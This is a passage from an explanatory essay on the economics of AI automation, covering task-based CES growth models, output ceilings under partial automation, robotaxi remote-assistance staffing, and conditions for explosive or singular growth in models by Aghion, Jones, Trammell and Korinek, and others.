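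The ceiling on output passes any given level before the share of automated tasks reaches 100 percent, so even the ceiling doesn't jump from a modest number to infinity. The clearest discontinuity is in output per machine, Y/K. At 99 percent automation, Y/K is 0.93 with 1,000 machines per worker, 0.51 with 10,000 and 0.0099 with a million. As the number of machines grows without limit, Y/K approaches zero at any share below 100 percent, including 99.99 percent, but at exactly 100 percent it never falls below 1.

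Output per machine, Y/K, therefore goes to 0 if the number of machines K goes to infinity first and the automated share β then goes to 1. In the reverse order, it goes to 1. The order matters because, for any share below 100 percent, output per machine drops only after the number of machines passes a threshold, and that threshold rises without limit as the share approaches 100 percent.

Korinek and Suh's upper bound on output has the same property. They suppose that people keep adding machines until the return on one more is just enough to cover wear and compensate savers for waiting. As long as some tasks still need people, the return eventually falls to that level, so both the stock of machines and output have finite upper bounds. Once machines can do every task, the return stays at A. If A is above that level, savers keep adding machines and the bounds become infinite.

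Economists call a result knife-edge if it holds at one exact value of a parameter and fails at every other value. The absence of a ceiling on output is knife-edge because it holds at β = 1 but fails even at β = 0.9999. However, the output of an economy with a given stock of machines is not knife-edge, and the model doesn't imply that output would jump when a machine took over the last task, or that an economy at 99.99 percent automation would look much like today's.

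But the difference between nearly full and full automation does matter for an economy that keeps accumulating machines while its automated share stays fixed. The closer that share is to 100 percent, the more machines per worker the economy can accumulate before its output falls behind that of a fully automated one. At 99 percent automation, output begins to fall behind at 99 machines per worker and, with σ = 0.5, is half the fully automated level at about 10,200. At 99.9 percent, the corresponding figures are 999 and about a million machines per worker.

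Growth simulations show the same pattern. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, an online post, takes a 2023 model by Davidson and caps automation at 99 percent. With the cap, the model's peak growth of world output falls only from 85 to 81 percent a year, but double-digit growth ends in 2100 instead of continuing forever.

### What counts as the last task

When tasks form a continuum, a single task has no weight. If machines did every task except one, β would therefore equal 1, and output would have no ceiling even if nobody did the remaining task. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge in a footnote that output can't exceed the weakest link only if there is a discrete number of tasks. In a continuum, "the last task" has to mean a group of tasks with positive weight, such as the last 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

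If there are n separate, equally important tasks, each has a weight of 1/n, and automating all but one gives β = 1 − 1/n. Output then cannot exceed n^(1/(1−σ)) times what the same people would produce without machines. The last task holds output down only if there are more than n − 1 machines per worker.

| Number of tasks | Machines per worker before the last task matters | Ceiling at σ = 0.3 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 |
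|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 27 | 100 |
| 100 | 99 | 720 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 518,000 | 100,000,000 |

How much the last task matters depends on how finely we divide the work. It is a serious constraint if an economy has ten broad tasks, but if there are 10,000 narrow tasks of equal importance, it hardly matters until machines outnumber people 10,000 to one.

This conclusion depends on everyone moving to the last task. With 10,000 tasks, the entire workforce would have to become good at a single narrow occupation. If only the people who already do that task keep doing it, the ceiling is 10,000 times the all-human level at σ = 0.5, instead of 100 million times, and only about 52 times at σ = 0.3. Tasks also differ in importance, and one heavily weighted task can limit output far more than a typical task would.

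### When is something "fully" automated?

People can go on working even when machines can do every task. In *Automation and economic growth in a task-based neoclassical growth model*, Ikeshita, Uchida and Nakamura (2023) assume that every task can be automated and that firms automate as many as is profitable. They use σ = 1, but their result resembles Korinek and Suh's. Output is proportional to the combined input of machines and people, and if a unit of each does the same amount of work, machines do a share K/(K+L) of the tasks. As machines accumulate, output grows without a ceiling and this share approaches 100 percent, but it never reaches 100 percent while anyone is still working.

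Conversely, an economy could employ very few people and still have a ceiling. Suppose a company runs a fleet of driverless taxis with one human supervisor. If the supervisor only signs the annual accounts, the company can double its fleet without needing any more of that work, so the job doesn't limit output. But if one person can supervise only 1,000 taxis, a fleet of 2,000 needs two people, and the number of available supervisors limits the number of taxis. The human tasks in the CES formula are like this second kind of job, because when σ is below 1, a fixed amount of work on them can support only a limited amount of output.

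Real driverless taxis are closer to the second case. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. A human taxi driver in a city might cover 20 miles in an hour. If Waymo could never exceed 340 miles per agent-hour, remote assistance would limit driving to about 17 times what the same number of people could drive themselves. However, Waymo may have more agents on duty than the cars need, and the miles per agent-hour can rise as the software improves.

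Waymo says its agents answer questions from the driving software, which can reject their advice, and don't watch the cars continuously. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven US companies questioned used remote assistants, and that all seven refused to disclose how often these people step in. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much of the driving work people still do.

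The usual vocabulary doesn't clearly separate almost full automation from full automation. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the industry standard J3016, which defines remote assistance as human advice to a vehicle "in driverless operation" when its automated system meets a situation it can't manage. A car can therefore count as driverless while it needs a person's help to continue.

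Driving is also only one part of running a taxi service. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, describes research by Kaplan and colleagues on the work that remains, including remote assistance, roadside help, maintenance, cleaning and customer support. The researchers estimate from their models that replacing traditional taxis with driverless ones could cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 percent. Even if machines did all the driving, the service would still need about 24 to 43 percent of its frontline workers. If the number of rides stayed the same, each remaining worker would support 2.3 to 4.2 times as many rides as before.

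Some apparently automated services need even more human work than this. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a study of delivery robots, found that operators followed the robots, dressed to blend into the crowd and carrying controllers in case something went wrong. It also found that store staff had to take over coordination they had previously shared with human delivery riders. If every robot needs its own follower, adding robots does little to relieve the shortage of people, however much of the steering the software does.

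The last bit of human work may also remain because automating it costs too much. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the cost of AI rises steeply as a task demands greater accuracy, so it is often cheapest for AI to do most of a task and people to do the rest. It argues that this division will last for many tasks rather than give way to full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly suggest that, even if AI could do everything, their human share f could represent tasks where running AI costs about as much as hiring a person, or more. But if the remaining human work became a serious bottleneck, its price would rise, and firms would have more reason to pay to automate it.

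The case for a permanent human supervisor is stronger if checking AI's work takes more human time as AI does more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that it does, and that using more AI agents without more human oversight produces output that only appears useful and reduces the capital stock. In that case, oversight is a weak link that limits total output, even if few people do it at first. The argument depends on AI systems being unable to do the checking themselves. If they can, or if one person can reliably check an ever-larger amount of work, the last supervisor could keep the job without limiting output.

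## How fast can output grow while some tasks still need people?

The ceiling applies to the level of output rather than its growth rate. Economists call a one-time rise in output a level effect and a lasting rise in the growth rate a growth effect. A large level effect that arrives within a few years can still mean very fast growth for a while. How fast output can grow before every task is automated therefore depends on whether the automated share of tasks stays fixed, rises steadily or jumps.

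### When the automated share stays fixed

Suppose an economy has 99 percent automation, σ = 0.5, A = 1, one worker and ten machines. Each year it saves 20 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its machines to wear. Each unit of saved output builds one machine. In the first year, output is 11, so the economy builds 2.2 machines, loses 0.5 and starts the second year with 11.7.

The next table compares this economy over time with one that starts in the same position but has machines that can do every task.

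| Year | Machines per worker at 99% | Output at 99% | Output at 100% | Growth over the next year at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 15.5% |
| 10 | 45 | 46 | 46 | 15.1% |
| 15 | 91 | 92 | 92 | 15.1% |
| 20 | 184 | 184 | 185 | 14.7% |
| 30 | 723 | 687 | 750 | 12.9% |
| 40 | 2,445 | 1,997 | 3,035 | 8.9% |
| 50 | 6,131 | 3,848 | 12,281 | 4.5% |
| 60 | 11,086 | 5,308 | 49,685 | 2.1% |
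| Long run | 30,199 | 7,550 | no limit | 0% |

The two economies are identical for about 15 years, until there are 99 machines per worker. After that, the last 1 percent of tasks gradually starts to hold output back. In year 30 the partly automated economy still produces 92 percent as much as the fully automated one, and its growth doesn't fall below 10 percent a year until year 38. Its output eventually settles at 7,550, below the ceiling of 10,000, because by then all saving goes to replacing worn-out machines.

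With σ = 0.3, the first 15 years would be the same, but output would level off at about 708. Complementarity affects how long fast growth lasts but has no effect on growth while machines are scarce.

In this example growth slows to zero because people never get better at their tasks. Suppose they improve by 2 percent a year, perhaps because nurses learn better ways of caring for patients. The ceiling then rises by 2 percent a year, and output growth slows to 2 percent instead of zero. Trammell and Korinek state the general rule that when inputs are strong complements, output growth converges to the growth rate of the slowest-growing input. More workers raise total output in the same way but don't raise output per person.

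Better machines bring output closer to the ceiling but don't change this long-run rate. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, within tasks in the US sectors they study, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labor. If automation stopped at some fixed share of tasks, the slower growth in labor productivity would eventually determine how fast output grows.

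### When machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year

Now suppose the automation rate is a constant θ (theta), so each year machines take over a fraction θ of the tasks people still do. If θ is 2 percent, the human share of tasks halves about every 35 years, getting closer to zero but never reaching it.

The output ceiling is L(1−β)^(−1/(1−σ)). When 1−β falls at the rate θ, we can find the growth of the ceiling by multiplying that rate by the exponent:

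Growth of the ceiling = θ/(1−σ)

With θ = 2 percent and σ = 0.5, the ceiling rises 4 percent a year. If saving is high enough for the stock of machines to keep pace with the ceiling, output grows at the same rate. Some tasks always need people, and output is finite in every year, but growth does not slow over time.

This works because automation has the same effect as making workers more productive. We can rewrite the CES formula as:

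Y = [(B·K)^((σ−1)/σ) + (C·L)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here B = β^(−1/(1−σ)) measures how effective each machine is, and C = (1−β)^(−1/(1−σ)) does the same for each worker. With σ = 0.5, they change as follows:

| Automated share | Effectiveness of machines (B) | Effectiveness of labor (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.23 | 100 |
| 99% | 1.02 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 | no limit |

Automation makes labor more effective and machines less effective. Aghion and colleagues call it labor-augmenting and capital-depleting, and they describe the result as surprising because one might expect automation to make capital more productive. The stock of machines stays the same but is spread over more tasks, so each task gets fewer machines, while people concentrate on fewer tasks and do more of each. If σ were above 1, automation would instead be labor-depleting and capital-augmenting.

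Suppose the economy has 100 machines and one worker. At σ = 0.5, we can again treat the formula as adding up the days needed to make one unit of output. With half the tasks automated, the automated tasks take 0.0025 days and the human tasks take 0.25. At 90 percent automation, the automated tasks take 0.0081 days, more than three times as long, but the human tasks take only 0.01. Output rises from about 4 to 55 units a day because the time saved on human tasks far exceeds the time added on automated ones.

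Because labor effectiveness can rise forever while machine effectiveness can't fall below 1, further automation acts almost entirely like an improvement in labor once most tasks are automated. In standard growth theory, that is the type of progress that can sustain steady growth with stable shares of income for capital and labor. Trammell and Korinek point out that one could therefore see automation as the underlying cause of the growth of the past two centuries. On that view, AI would continue the existing trend by pushing β closer to 1, unless it made the automation rate much higher.

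The past value of θ is hard to estimate. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. If automation contributed 1 percentage point of about 2 percent annual growth, the formula gives θ = 0.7 percent at σ = 0.3, which halves the human share of tasks about once a century. For automation to produce 10 percent growth, θ would have to be 7 percent, which halves that share about every decade. This comparison is loose because the formula leaves out improvement in the machines, while Jones and Tonetti see the main benefit of automation as handing tasks to machines that keep improving.

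### Why labor can keep most of the income

Aghion and colleagues simulate this path from a starting point with no automation, setting the automation rate so that labor effectiveness rises 2 percent a year. Growth settles at a steady rate. Capital's share of income climbs from zero to about one third and stays there, so people still receive about two thirds of income even as their share of tasks shrinks toward zero.

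Suppose σ = 0.5 and θ = 1 percent, which give 2 percent growth. Machine input on each automated task grows 2 percent a year, while labor on each human task grows only 1 percent, as the same workforce concentrates on fewer tasks. Human tasks therefore become 1 percent scarcer each year relative to automated ones. At σ = 0.5, this raises their relative price by 2 percent a year, so spending on each human task rises by 1 percent a year relative to spending on each automated task. The number of human tasks falls by 1 percent a year, which offsets that rise.

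Capital's total share of GDP holds steady only because machines keep taking over new tasks. The share that goes to work automated earlier, such as agriculture, keeps falling.

The figure of one third depends on the numbers they chose. In the long run, capital's share is:

Capital share = ((g + δ)/s)^((1−σ)/σ)

Here g is the growth rate of output, δ is the rate at which capital wears out and s is the saving rate, with A = 1. If growth is 2 percent, wear is 5 percent, saving is 20 percent and σ = 0.5, the capital share is 35 percent. If σ is 0.3 and the other values stay the same, the share is only 9 percent. So the model can combine nearly complete automation with a stable capital share, but it doesn't predict that the share will be one third.

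### When automation outruns saving

Output can grow at the rate θ/(1−σ) only if the economy can build machines fast enough. Even if machines did every task, output would be about equal to the number of machines, so if the economy saved 20 percent of output and 5 percent of machines wore out each year, the stock could grow by only about 15 percent a year. If the ceiling rises faster than that, output falls further and further below it, and the shortage of machines determines growth.

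The next table gives long-run growth and capital's share of income for various automation rates, with the same saving and wear.

| Remaining tasks automated each year (θ) | Growth at σ = 0.3 | Capital share at σ = 0.3 | Growth at σ = 0.5 | Capital share at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 7% | 2% | 35% |
| 3% | 4.3% | 17% | 6% | 55% |
| 5% | 7.1% | 31% | 10% | 75% |
| 7.5% | 10.7% | 57% | 15% | 100% |
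| 10% | 14.3% | 92% | 15% | 100% |

Aghion and colleagues note, in a footnote that credits the economist Pascual Restrepo, that if θ is high enough relative to saving, capital's share approaches 100 percent and the model becomes an AK growth model, in which output is proportional to capital alone. In this example, that happens at θ = 7.5 percent when σ = 0.5 and at θ = 10.5 percent when σ = 0.3.

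An economy can therefore grow indefinitely as fast as a fully automated one with the same saving rate, even while people still do some of the tasks. The share of tasks people do only has to shrink fast enough that it never becomes the main constraint. The 15 percent limit comes from assuming that a machine produces output equal to its own cost each year. If it produced twice its cost, the limit would be 35 percent. Growth would keep accelerating if machines kept improving after complete automation.

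### Adding other kinds of progress

The steady path requires automation to be the only source of progress, which Aghion and colleagues acknowledge is too extreme. Tractors, for example, kept improving after they replaced horses. If machines improve as well, growth stays balanced only if they improve at exactly the rate at which automation spreads them more thinly across tasks. Aghion and colleagues call this a knife-edge case, although they cite related research in which a similar balance might arise by choice.

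In another of their simulations, general productivity grows 2 percent a year, and automation proceeds at the rate that keeps capital's share of income constant for 150 years. Growth accelerates over this period as β rises, because output growth equals productivity growth plus β times the growth of the machine stock. If the machine stock grew about as fast as output, growth would be roughly 4 percent a year when β is one half and 8 percent when it is three quarters. Automation stops after year 150, so β is fixed from then on and growth has to fade back toward 2 percent.

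They also model automation as alternating between thirty years of steady progress and thirty years of none. This produces periods with a high capital share and slow growth, which they say at least superficially resemble the recent US experience. A long-run average can therefore be a poor guide to any one decade, even when the underlying technology has not changed.

Automation can also speed up research, which raises general productivity and therefore the ceiling on output. Aghion and colleagues apply the same task model to research. If machines do a fixed share of research tasks, human researchers limit progress. A one-time rise in that share then raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, as long as new ideas get harder to find. If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining research tasks each year, effective research effort grows at θ/(1−σ) even if the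 number of researchers stays constant.

Technology would grow more slowly than research effort. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that each 1 percent of growth in research effort sustains only about a third of a percent growth in technology. With θ = 3 percent and σ = 0.5, effective research effort would grow 6 percent a year and technology about 2 percent.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find much larger effects when research in one sector speeds up research in others and higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They add that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough. That condition matters because research that depended on a fixed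 share of human tasks would eventually slow down in the way just described.

### When automation comes in a burst

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could produce explosive growth even if its only lasting result is a higher level of output. They define explosive growth as annual world output more than 30 percent above its previous peak. In their main example, output rises 100-fold, which is 58 percent growth a year if spread evenly over ten years. Average growth would fall below 30 percent only if the rise took more than about 17 years.

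The strength of this argument depends on the size of the rise. The table converts several of the gains derived earlier into average annual growth.

| Source of the gain | Total rise in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% automated, σ = 0.5, workers move | 100-fold | 58% | 26% | 9.6% |
| 90% automated, σ = 0.3, workers move | 27-fold | 39% | 18% | 6.8% |
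| 90% automated, σ = 0.5, workers stay | 10-fold | 26% | 12% | 4.7% |
| 90% automated, σ = 0.3, workers stay | 2.7-fold | 10% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Unlimited cognitive work (a third of costs), σ = 0.3, workers stay | 1.19-fold | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

Erdil and Besiroglu give three caveats. First, machine input on automated tasks won't be unlimited. Second, the share of tasks that AI will leave to people is unknown, and they see no obvious reason within this argument why it should be below 25 percent. At 25 percent, the gain is 16-fold with σ = 0.5, or 32 percent a year over a decade, which only just meets their definition of explosive growth. Third, even if the total gain is right, the transition could take so long that growth never becomes explosive. They consider this argument less robust than their others for explosive growth and advise caution in relying on it.

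The growth in the ceiling also depends on the starting point. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did only 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If AI left people with a tenth of the tasks they do now, their share would fall to 1.9 percent, and the ceiling would still rise 100-fold. But if AI left them with 10 percent of all tasks, the ceiling would rise only 3.6-fold, or about 14 percent a year over a decade.

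Building the machines takes time too. Suppose an economy has settled at its long-run level with 90 percent automation, σ = 0.5, and the same saving and wear as before. It has 319 machines per worker and an output of about 80. If the automated share rises to 99 percent overnight, output jumps almost fourfold, to 315, because the economy already had more machines than it could use well. After that, growth depends on building more machines. Output reaches about 1,090 after ten years, or 14 times its original level, and 95 times that level in the long run.

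Average growth over that decade is about 30 percent a year, far below the 58 percent that a 100-fold rise would require. With σ = 0.3, the long-run gain is smaller, about 27-fold, but output still rises about 14-fold in the first decade. Over ten years, output depends more on how many machines there are at the start and how quickly more can be built than on the height of the new ceiling. The example is generous because it assumes that firms adopt the new technology immediately and that every worker moves at once to the remaining tasks and does them equally well.

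### Simulations with partial automation

The simulation that caps automation in Davidson's 2023 model combines these effects. In the original model, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on how much computation the largest training run so far used, and it eventually reaches 100 percent. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* sets a maximum share at which automation stops forever and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

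| Maximum automated share | Peak annual growth of world output | Period of double-digit growth | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | from 2037 | no end |
| 99% | 81% | 2037–2100 | 63 years |
| 95% | 71% | 2037–2084 | 47 years |
| 90% | 60% | 2038–2072 | 34 years |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 | 14 years |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 | 10 years |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 | 5 years |
| 20% | 6% | none | none |

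The cap shortens the period of fast growth much more than it lowers the peak. A 90 percent cap reduces peak growth by less than a third compared with no cap, but double-digit growth then lasts 34 years instead of forever. The same pattern appears in the worked example with 99 percent automation.

The dates in this older exercise are no longer a useful forecast. Its author treated automation at the time as zero, while noting that AI could already do more than 1 percent of economically relevant tasks. The growth rates also depend on the original model's assumptions about how quickly computing power can expand and how soon firms put new AI to use. Comparing the caps is more informative than looking at any single row.

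The same post models a version in which every task can eventually be automated but some need far more computation than others. If 30 percent of tasks need a billion times more, growth peaks at 35 percent a year, and full automation comes 24 years after double-digit growth begins. In some versions, particularly when the difficult tasks are few but very hard, growth peaks before full automation.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a newer model that also links computing power to automation and automation to output. It projects growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year during a transition of roughly a decade, even though tasks are complements (the default σ is about 0.6). Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with GATE's default settings, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, while growth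 above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent.

Even with three added obstacles, the model gives 12 percent growth at 40 percent automation, similar to the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. The obstacles are that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much automation is possible, and workers can't move to other tasks.

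The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task, and its simulated economy invests heavily in advance because of the expected payoff. These results therefore don't describe an economy whose automation stops at 30 or 40 percent. At σ = 0.6, automating 30 percent of human tasks raises labor's effectiveness only about 2.5-fold, even if workers move to the remaining tasks. That is enough for about five years of 20 percent growth, after which growth must slow unless automation goes further.

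Potlogea and Ho don't believe their model's exact numbers, and they consider its default prediction of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, while actual commitments were in the hundreds of billions. The model also lets AI replace labor in physical tasks without robots, which makes growth too fast, but it leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which makes growth too slow. The simulations are therefore better evidence that complementary tasks are compatible with rapid growth than that such growth is coming.

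Jones expects a slower path, arguing that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. With σ = 0.3, automating 40 percent of human tasks raises the ceiling on output about twofold if the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, but by only 25 percent if they don't. Spread over a decade, these gains add 7.5 or 2.2 percentage points a year to growth, so much of the disagreement is about σ, how easily workers move and how quickly automation spreads.

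An economy whose output grows 30 percent a year becomes about 14 times larger in ten years, and one that grows 10 percent a year becomes 2.6 times larger. A ceiling rules out such a decade only if it is below the corresponding multiple of current output. With perfect cognitive work, σ = 0.3 and no movement of workers, the ceiling is 1.19 times current output, which rules out a decade of growth at either rate. The 99 percent automated economy that starts with an output of 11 has a ceiling about 900 times its starting output, which puts no practical limit on its growth in the first decade.

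## What happens to growth once every task is automated?

While people still do some of the essential tasks, an economy without workers would produce nothing, however many machines it had. If machines could do every task, total output would be A(K + L), where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A is the output of each machine or worker. Workers would still add to output, but production would no longer require them. An economy with 30,000 machines per worker would lose only about one part in 30,000 of its output if it lost all its workers. As machines accumulated, output would become practically proportional to K.

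Saving then works differently. Under partial automation, each new machine eventually adds less than the one before, because the amount of human work doesn't grow with the machines. Under full automation, 10 percent more machines can do 10 percent more of every task, so each new machine adds as much as the last one did. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at this rate once labor is a negligible part of the total:

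Growth rate = sA − δ

This is the AK growth of the previous section. It needs only reinvestment, not new workers or better machines. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With the same saving and wear as before and A = 1, growth is 15 percent a year and never slows.

### The step from a settled economy

The previous section's economy with 99 percent automation, σ = 0.5 and one worker settled at about 30,200 machines and an output of 7,550. Each year it saves 1,510, just enough to replace the 1,510 machines that wear out, so it doesn't grow.

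If machines suddenly became able to do the last 1 percent of tasks, output would rise to about 30,200, or four times its old level, before anyone built a new machine. Saving would rise to 6,040 a year while wear stayed at 1,510, so the stock of machines would grow by 4,530, or 15 percent, in the first year.

The size of the jump hardly depends on how much was automated beforehand:

| Automated share before | Machines per worker | Output before | Output just after full automation | Increase |
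|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 3.75 | 16 | 4.27-fold |
| 90% | 319 | 80 | 320 | 4.01-fold |
| 99% | 30,199 | 7,550 | 30,200 | 4.00-fold |
| 99.9% | 3.0 million | 750,500 | 3.0 million | 4.00-fold |

Automating the last tenth of a percent of tasks therefore raises output by about the same proportion as automating the last half of them. An economy settles when wear on its machines uses up all its saving, at a ratio of machines to output of s/δ, here 20/5 = 4. Full automation makes output about A times the number of machines, so output rises by a factor of A times that ratio. The value of σ affects how rich the settled economy is but not this factor. With σ = 0.3, output would also rise fourfold, from about 708 to 2,830.

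The jump in output and the later growth rate both depend on A. If A were 0.5, output would only double, and growth would then be 5 percent a year. If A were 0.25, full automation would do almost nothing for output or growth, because a machine would produce a quarter of its cost each year, and the fifth of that which is saved would only just cover replacing the machine.

As the previous section showed, the settled economy with 319 machines per worker would get nearly all of this jump from 99 percent automation. The last 1 percent of tasks would matter more later. After ten years, output would be about 1,300 with full automation, compared with 1,090 at 99 percent, and only the fully automated economy would keep growing at 15 percent.

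The fourfold jump also requires a long period of stagnation first. The economy that started at 99 percent automation with ten machines per worker was still far from settled after 60 years. Automating the last tasks in year 30 would have immediately raised output by only 5 percent, and annual growth from 13 to 15 percent. The immediate rise in output would have been 22 percent in year 40 and 109 percent in year 60. If full automation came soon after 99 percent automation, people might not notice when the last task was automated.

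### How fast would a fully automated economy grow?

The 15 percent figure comes from round numbers. Korinek and Suh get growth of 18 percent a year in their simulations, with A = 0.5 and 10 percent of machines wearing out each year. People in their model choose how much to save, and they save 56 percent of output because the return on machines is so high. If they saved only 20 percent, the economy would not grow, because each year's new machines would equal 10 percent of the stock (0.2 × 0.5), just enough to replace those that wear out.

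In their calibration of today's economy, 61 percent of tasks are automated and there are 4.6 machines per worker. Overnight full automation would then raise output by about 31 percent, much less than fourfold, partly because A is lower and partly because the economy hasn't accumulated machines it can't use well.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the growth rate from the cost of an artificial worker. They estimated in 2023 that enough computing hardware to match a human brain cost about $15,000. If AI software used that hardware as efficiently as the brain does, and each system did as much work as an average US worker, their model would give growth above 30 percent a year at saving rates of about 20 percent or more. Delays of a few years between investing and getting new AI workers would reduce growth only slightly.

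The $15,000 covers only computing. A machine that does nursing or plumbing also needs a body, which costs money and wears out. In the model, growth before subtracting wear is proportional to the cost per artificial worker raised to the power −0.7. If each one cost $150,000, a saving rate of 20 percent would give growth of about 6 percent a year before subtracting wear. So the price of robots could matter as much as the price of computing, but the model doesn't include an estimate of what robots able to do every physical task would cost.

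### When technology keeps improving

If A is fixed, a fully automated economy grows at a constant rate. If A rises each year as machines improve, the growth rate rises too. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They read Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as predicting Type I and an earlier essay by Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II.

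Automating all goods production gives a Type I explosion. If technology A improves at a steady rate g, output grows at the rate g + sA − δ. If A starts at 1 and rises 2 percent a year, with the same saving and wear as before, growth starts at 17 percent a year and reaches 37 percent after 35 years, when A has doubled. Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about preferences, even if people save less as they get richer, saving can't fall fast enough to stop this acceleration.

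A Type II explosion can occur when machines do all the research, even if people still do all the other work. In Aghion and colleagues' example, output is A·L, so better technology raises what each worker can make. Part of output goes into machines, and machines produce new technology:

dA/dt = K·A^φ

Here dA/dt is the rate at which technology improves, and φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects research. Past discoveries make new ones easier if φ is positive and harder if it is negative.

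Since better technology pays for more machines, K grows along with A. If we simply replace K with A, the equation becomes dA/dt = A^(1+φ), and its solution is:

A(t) = (A₀^(−φ) − φt)^(−1/φ)

A₀ is the starting level of technology. If φ is positive, the expression in brackets shrinks to zero at time t* = 1/(φ·A₀^φ), and A becomes infinite. A₀^φ is also the initial growth rate of technology, so if technology starts out growing 2 percent a year and φ is 0.5, t* is 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years away. If φ is 0.1, it is 500 years away.

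Replacing K with A is a shortcut, because machines grow more slowly than technology in this example. Aghion and colleagues show that the growth rate of technology still rises at least as fast as A^(φ/2), which is enough to produce infinite output in finite time.

The next table gives annual growth rates at particular moments in the two cases, using the numbers above.

| Year | Goods production automated (Type I) | Research automated, φ = 0.5 (Type II) |
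|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 2% |
| 50 | 51% | 4% |
| 90 | 118% | 20% |
| 99 | 142% | 200% |
| 100 | 145% | infinite |

The Type II economy grows more slowly than the Type I economy for the first 98 years. The type of explosion describes how the equations eventually behave and is a poor guide to which economy grows faster in the next few decades. Infinite output is impossible, so in a Type II case something left out of the model must limit output before t*.

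Whether automated research leads to an explosion in this example depends on whether φ is above zero, and the evidence for the whole economy suggests that it isn't. If doubling the machines doubles the research, the estimate that each 1 percent of growth in research effort sustains a third of a percent of growth in technology corresponds to φ = −2. Trammell and Korinek conclude that with this φ and a constant population, automating research alone would not sustain even steady growth. If the population grew 1 percent a year, automating research would raise technology's long-run growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

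But the ratio varies a lot between fields, and an explosion requires a ratio above 1. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of three fifths that corrects for a decline in average ability as more people became researchers. That decline wouldn't affect AI, since a lab could run many copies of its best model. Trammell and Korinek put the ratio at about 5 for semiconductors, if that industry hasn't benefited from research elsewhere, and above 1 for the efficiency of AI software. These figures make a runaway improvement in computing more plausible than one in the whole economy.

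### An explosion with only part of the work automated

When σ is 1, growth can explode even though people still do some of the tasks in both production and research. Let a be the automated share of tasks in goods production and b the automated share in research. With constant numbers of workers and researchers, Aghion and colleagues' model becomes:

Y ∝ A^m·K^a and dA/dt ∝ K^b·A^φ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and m is the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1 percent. Output becomes infinite in finite time if:

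m·b > (1−a)(1−φ)

The condition describes a feedback loop between technology and machines. Better technology raises output and therefore investment, so a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises the stock of machines by m/(1−a) percent. More machines speed up research, so a 1 percent increase in machines eventually improves technology by b/(1−φ) percent. If the product of these two numbers is above 1, each improvement in technology eventually leads to a larger one.

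Suppose half of all tasks in both production and research are automated, with φ = 0.5 and m = 1. A 1 percent improvement in technology leads to 2 percent more machines, which lead to a further 2 percent improvement in technology, so growth explodes even though people still do half the tasks.

The required level of automation depends heavily on φ. If m is 1 and the automated share is the same in production and research, an explosion requires automating more than the following share:

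| Effect of past discoveries on research | φ | Automated share needed at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| They make new ones easier | 0.5 | 33% |
| No effect | 0 | 50% |
| They make new ones much harder | −2 | 75% |

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same kind of condition for an economy with fully automated research. Using an estimate of 0.32 for the effect of research effort on technology, they find that growth explodes if the exponent on capital in production is above 0.68. Capital's share of income, which would equal that exponent in a competitive Cobb-Douglas economy, is now well below 0.68.

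The original proof of the condition had a mistake in its last step, but correcting it did not change the condition. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, credits Philip Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof. Jones also gives a shorter proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced in December 2025. This proof replaces K and A with the powers K^(1−a) and A^(1−φ), which removes the diminishing returns from each equation and leaves only the feedback between them.

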